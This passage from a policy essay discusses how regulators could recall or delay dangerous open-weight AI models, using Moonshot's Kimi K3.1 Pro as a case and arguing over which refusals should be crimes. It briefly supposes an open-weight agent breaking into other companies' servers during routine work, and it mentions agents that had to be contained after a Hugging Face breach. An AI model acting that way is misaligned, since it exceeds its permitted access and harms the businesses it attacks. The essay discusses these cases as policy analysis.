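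Warnings work when users do not want the defect. A bank that learned its open-weight model leaked customer data would replace it without being threatened. But recalls of ordinary consumer goods recover only a small share of them, even though the owners do not want to keep a dangerous product. Some people do want a model that will help them break into computers, and they could learn from a public warning which one to look for. The regulator should therefore describe a dangerous ability in general terms and send the technical details only to hubs and companies that need them.

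### How much use would stop?

The effect of a recall depends heavily on where people run the model. Suppose an order stops 90 percent of use on hosted services (the rest is on servers abroad) and 25 percent of use on private machines (mostly at businesses that obey a notice). If hosted services account for a share *h* of all use, the order stops a share of 0.9*h* + 0.25(1 − *h*) of all use.

Some customers of the hosted services will find another way to use the model, so the last column of the table assumes that a fifth of the hosted use that the order stops will resume elsewhere.

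| Use on hosted services | Use on private machines | Use that stops | Use that stops if a fifth of the stopped hosted use moves elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 77% | 63% |
| 50% | 50% | 58% | 49% |
| 20% | 80% | 38% | 34% |

These percentages are invented, but the pattern should hold for real models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others run on a personal device. Kimi K3.1 Pro is too big for consumer machines even when compressed, so most of its users probably depend on a company with a data centre. It belongs near the top of the table, and a model that fits on a laptop belongs near the bottom. A recall would therefore work best on the largest open-weight models, which are also likely to be the most capable.

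A recall can stop most of a model's use without stopping most of the harm. Suppose ten users intend a serious attack, and eight have private copies and ignore the order. Even in the first row, where total use falls by 77 percent, the order would hinder at most two of the ten. If the danger were instead that the model sometimes damaged its users' files by mistake, the harm would fall roughly in line with use. A regulator should identify which kind of danger it faces before relying on a recall.

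### A publisher in Beijing

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi, launched K3.1 Pro in late October 2026 through its own apps and API. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face. Suppose an American regulator decided the next day that the model was too dangerous to stay on Hugging Face.

It could send Moonshot a recall order, but punishing a refusal would be as hard as it would have been for Italy to punish DeepSeek. The European Commission would be in only a slightly better position, because the AI Act requires a foreign provider of a model with systemic risk to appoint a representative in the EU, who could receive the order. The representative could pass the order on but could not remove anything from Moonshot's servers. The Chinese authorities could compel Moonshot to comply, but Article 286-1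 might not cover a refusal unless they found a suitable duty in Chinese law.

The American regulator would do better to send orders to US companies, including Hugging Face and the cloud companies that run Kimi. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) similarly thinks that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints.

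US officials have considered stronger measures, including putting Moonshot on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and issuing an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that an earlier plan to list several Chinese laboratories would have effectively barred US companies from using their models without a licence. The Entity List mainly controls what people may send to a listed company, so it is an awkward way to stop them from downloading models the company has already published. AsiaOne reported on 20 November that officials had not yet restricted or punished any Chinese AI company.

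Even if everyone in the United States obeyed the order, the model would still be running elsewhere. TechNode reports that Huawei has added support for K3.1 Pro on its own AI systems, so Chinese cloud companies could serve it without American chips. In Anthropic's statement on open-weight models, Dario Amodei argues that banning US businesses from using such models would do nothing about attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

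Amodei is probably right about deliberate attacks. But he also worries that powerful models may have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers never intended. That could happen at a respectable company. If an open-weight agent started breaking into other companies' servers while doing routine office work, ordering American businesses and their cloud hosts to stop running it would remove much of the danger in the United States.

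### Which refusals could fairly be crimes?

As with food recalls, the offence should cover refusing to take feasible steps, not failing to get every copy back. If the statute lists those steps, providers won't have to argue impossibility as a defence at trial.

| Step | Who can take it | Should refusing be a crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Close the publisher's download pages and hosted service | The publisher | Yes, after a short deadline |
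| Warn known customers and give the regulator a list of known copies | The publisher | Yes |
| Remove copies that the regulator has identified | A hub or cloud company that has received its own order | Yes |
| Search for altered copies | A hub that has received its own order | Only if it refuses to make the search the order describes |
| Stop using the model | A business that has received its own order | Yes, but with time to find a replacement unless the danger is immediate |
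| Recover or delete every copy in the world | Nobody | No |

Hubs, cloud companies and business users should each receive their own order before they risk prosecution. An order sent only to the publisher would not warn a small company in Ohio that its customer service software contains a recalled model. A hub could keep a simple record of the pages it removed, when it removed each one and the search terms it used, so that the regulator could check whether the pages had gone.

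Making it a crime for private individuals to keep a copy of the model would usually be a mistake. Many would not know that a program on their laptop contained it, and enforcing the ban would mean searching people's computers. Criminal law already covers someone who uses the model to attack a hospital. A legislature might accept a possession offence for a model that could design a pandemic virus, but it should debate that separately instead of hiding it in a recall power.

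The most serious refusal is publishing the weights after receiving an order not to. A provider that keeps a hosted model running a day past the order can still switch it off, but if it uploads the weights even an hour after the order, nobody can reliably reverse the damage. The longest prison sentences would be easier to justify for this than for any other breach of a halt order.

### Ordering a delay before release

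Because recall works so badly, the most useful time to act is before publication. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a hosted model for about 12 days before releasing the weights, and during that time it could still have withdrawn the model almost completely. A law could require providers of the most powerful models to host them before releasing the weights, for long enough to allow independent testing. If a model failed the tests, the regulator could order the provider to delay releasing the weights until it had fixed the problem.

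The argument for a delay is that officials cannot correct the mistake of allowing a dangerous model, whereas wrongly delaying a harmless one loses developers some weeks of work and the provider some business. Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. They would apply to every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and exempt weaker models such as those from startups and universities.

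More than 270 companies and organisations have signed the industry letter, according to Microsoft. They ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Microsoft and Nvidia Lead Push Against US Open-Source AI Restrictions*. The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability that they can study and adapt. They also warn that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

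The attack on Hugging Face gives the signatories a good example. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that an open-weight Chinese model helped contain OpenAI's agents. If a regulator had delayed that model for a year, Hugging Face would have had one fewer tool in the emergency. Amodei replies that in other fields, access may help attackers more than defenders. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute.

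Neither one successful defence nor a hypothetical virus can settle that dispute. Amodei reasonably suggests testing each model to decide the matter, but his company has something to gain. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that laboratories with closed models stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, call this regulatory capture, meaning that safety rules could protect the largest companies from competition. To reduce that risk, the tests should have published pass marks, and the examiners should have no financial ties to competing laboratories.

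Advocates also object to the tools governments might use, such as export controls. Just Security argues that these would make publishers check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would destroy open access and do little about misuse at home. That is a strong argument against permanently licensing all open weights, but a weaker one against delaying one model for a few weeks after it has failed a known test, because the weights would be open to everyone once the provider had fixed the problem. Tech Policy Press takes a similar middle position, calling bans a terrible idea but rejecting any exemption of open models from duties to reduce risk.

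In the United States, a delay would also have to survive a free-speech challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. For a delay order, these could include a fixed end date and prompt court review. If the provider could not fix the model by that date, officials would have to persuade a judge to extend the delay.

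The hardest objection to answer is that a national delay binds only the publishers a country can reach. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. A delay that covered only American publishers could leave the danger in place and send their users to Chinese competitors. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons out of self-interest.

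Without such cooperation, delaying a model's release can still give defenders some time. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, according to Hedlin. If a regulator held back the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous level of hacking ability, software companies might have a few more months to fix the flaws it could find, unless a foreign publisher released a similar model first. A few months would help much less against a new virus, because a vaccine has to reach billions of people.
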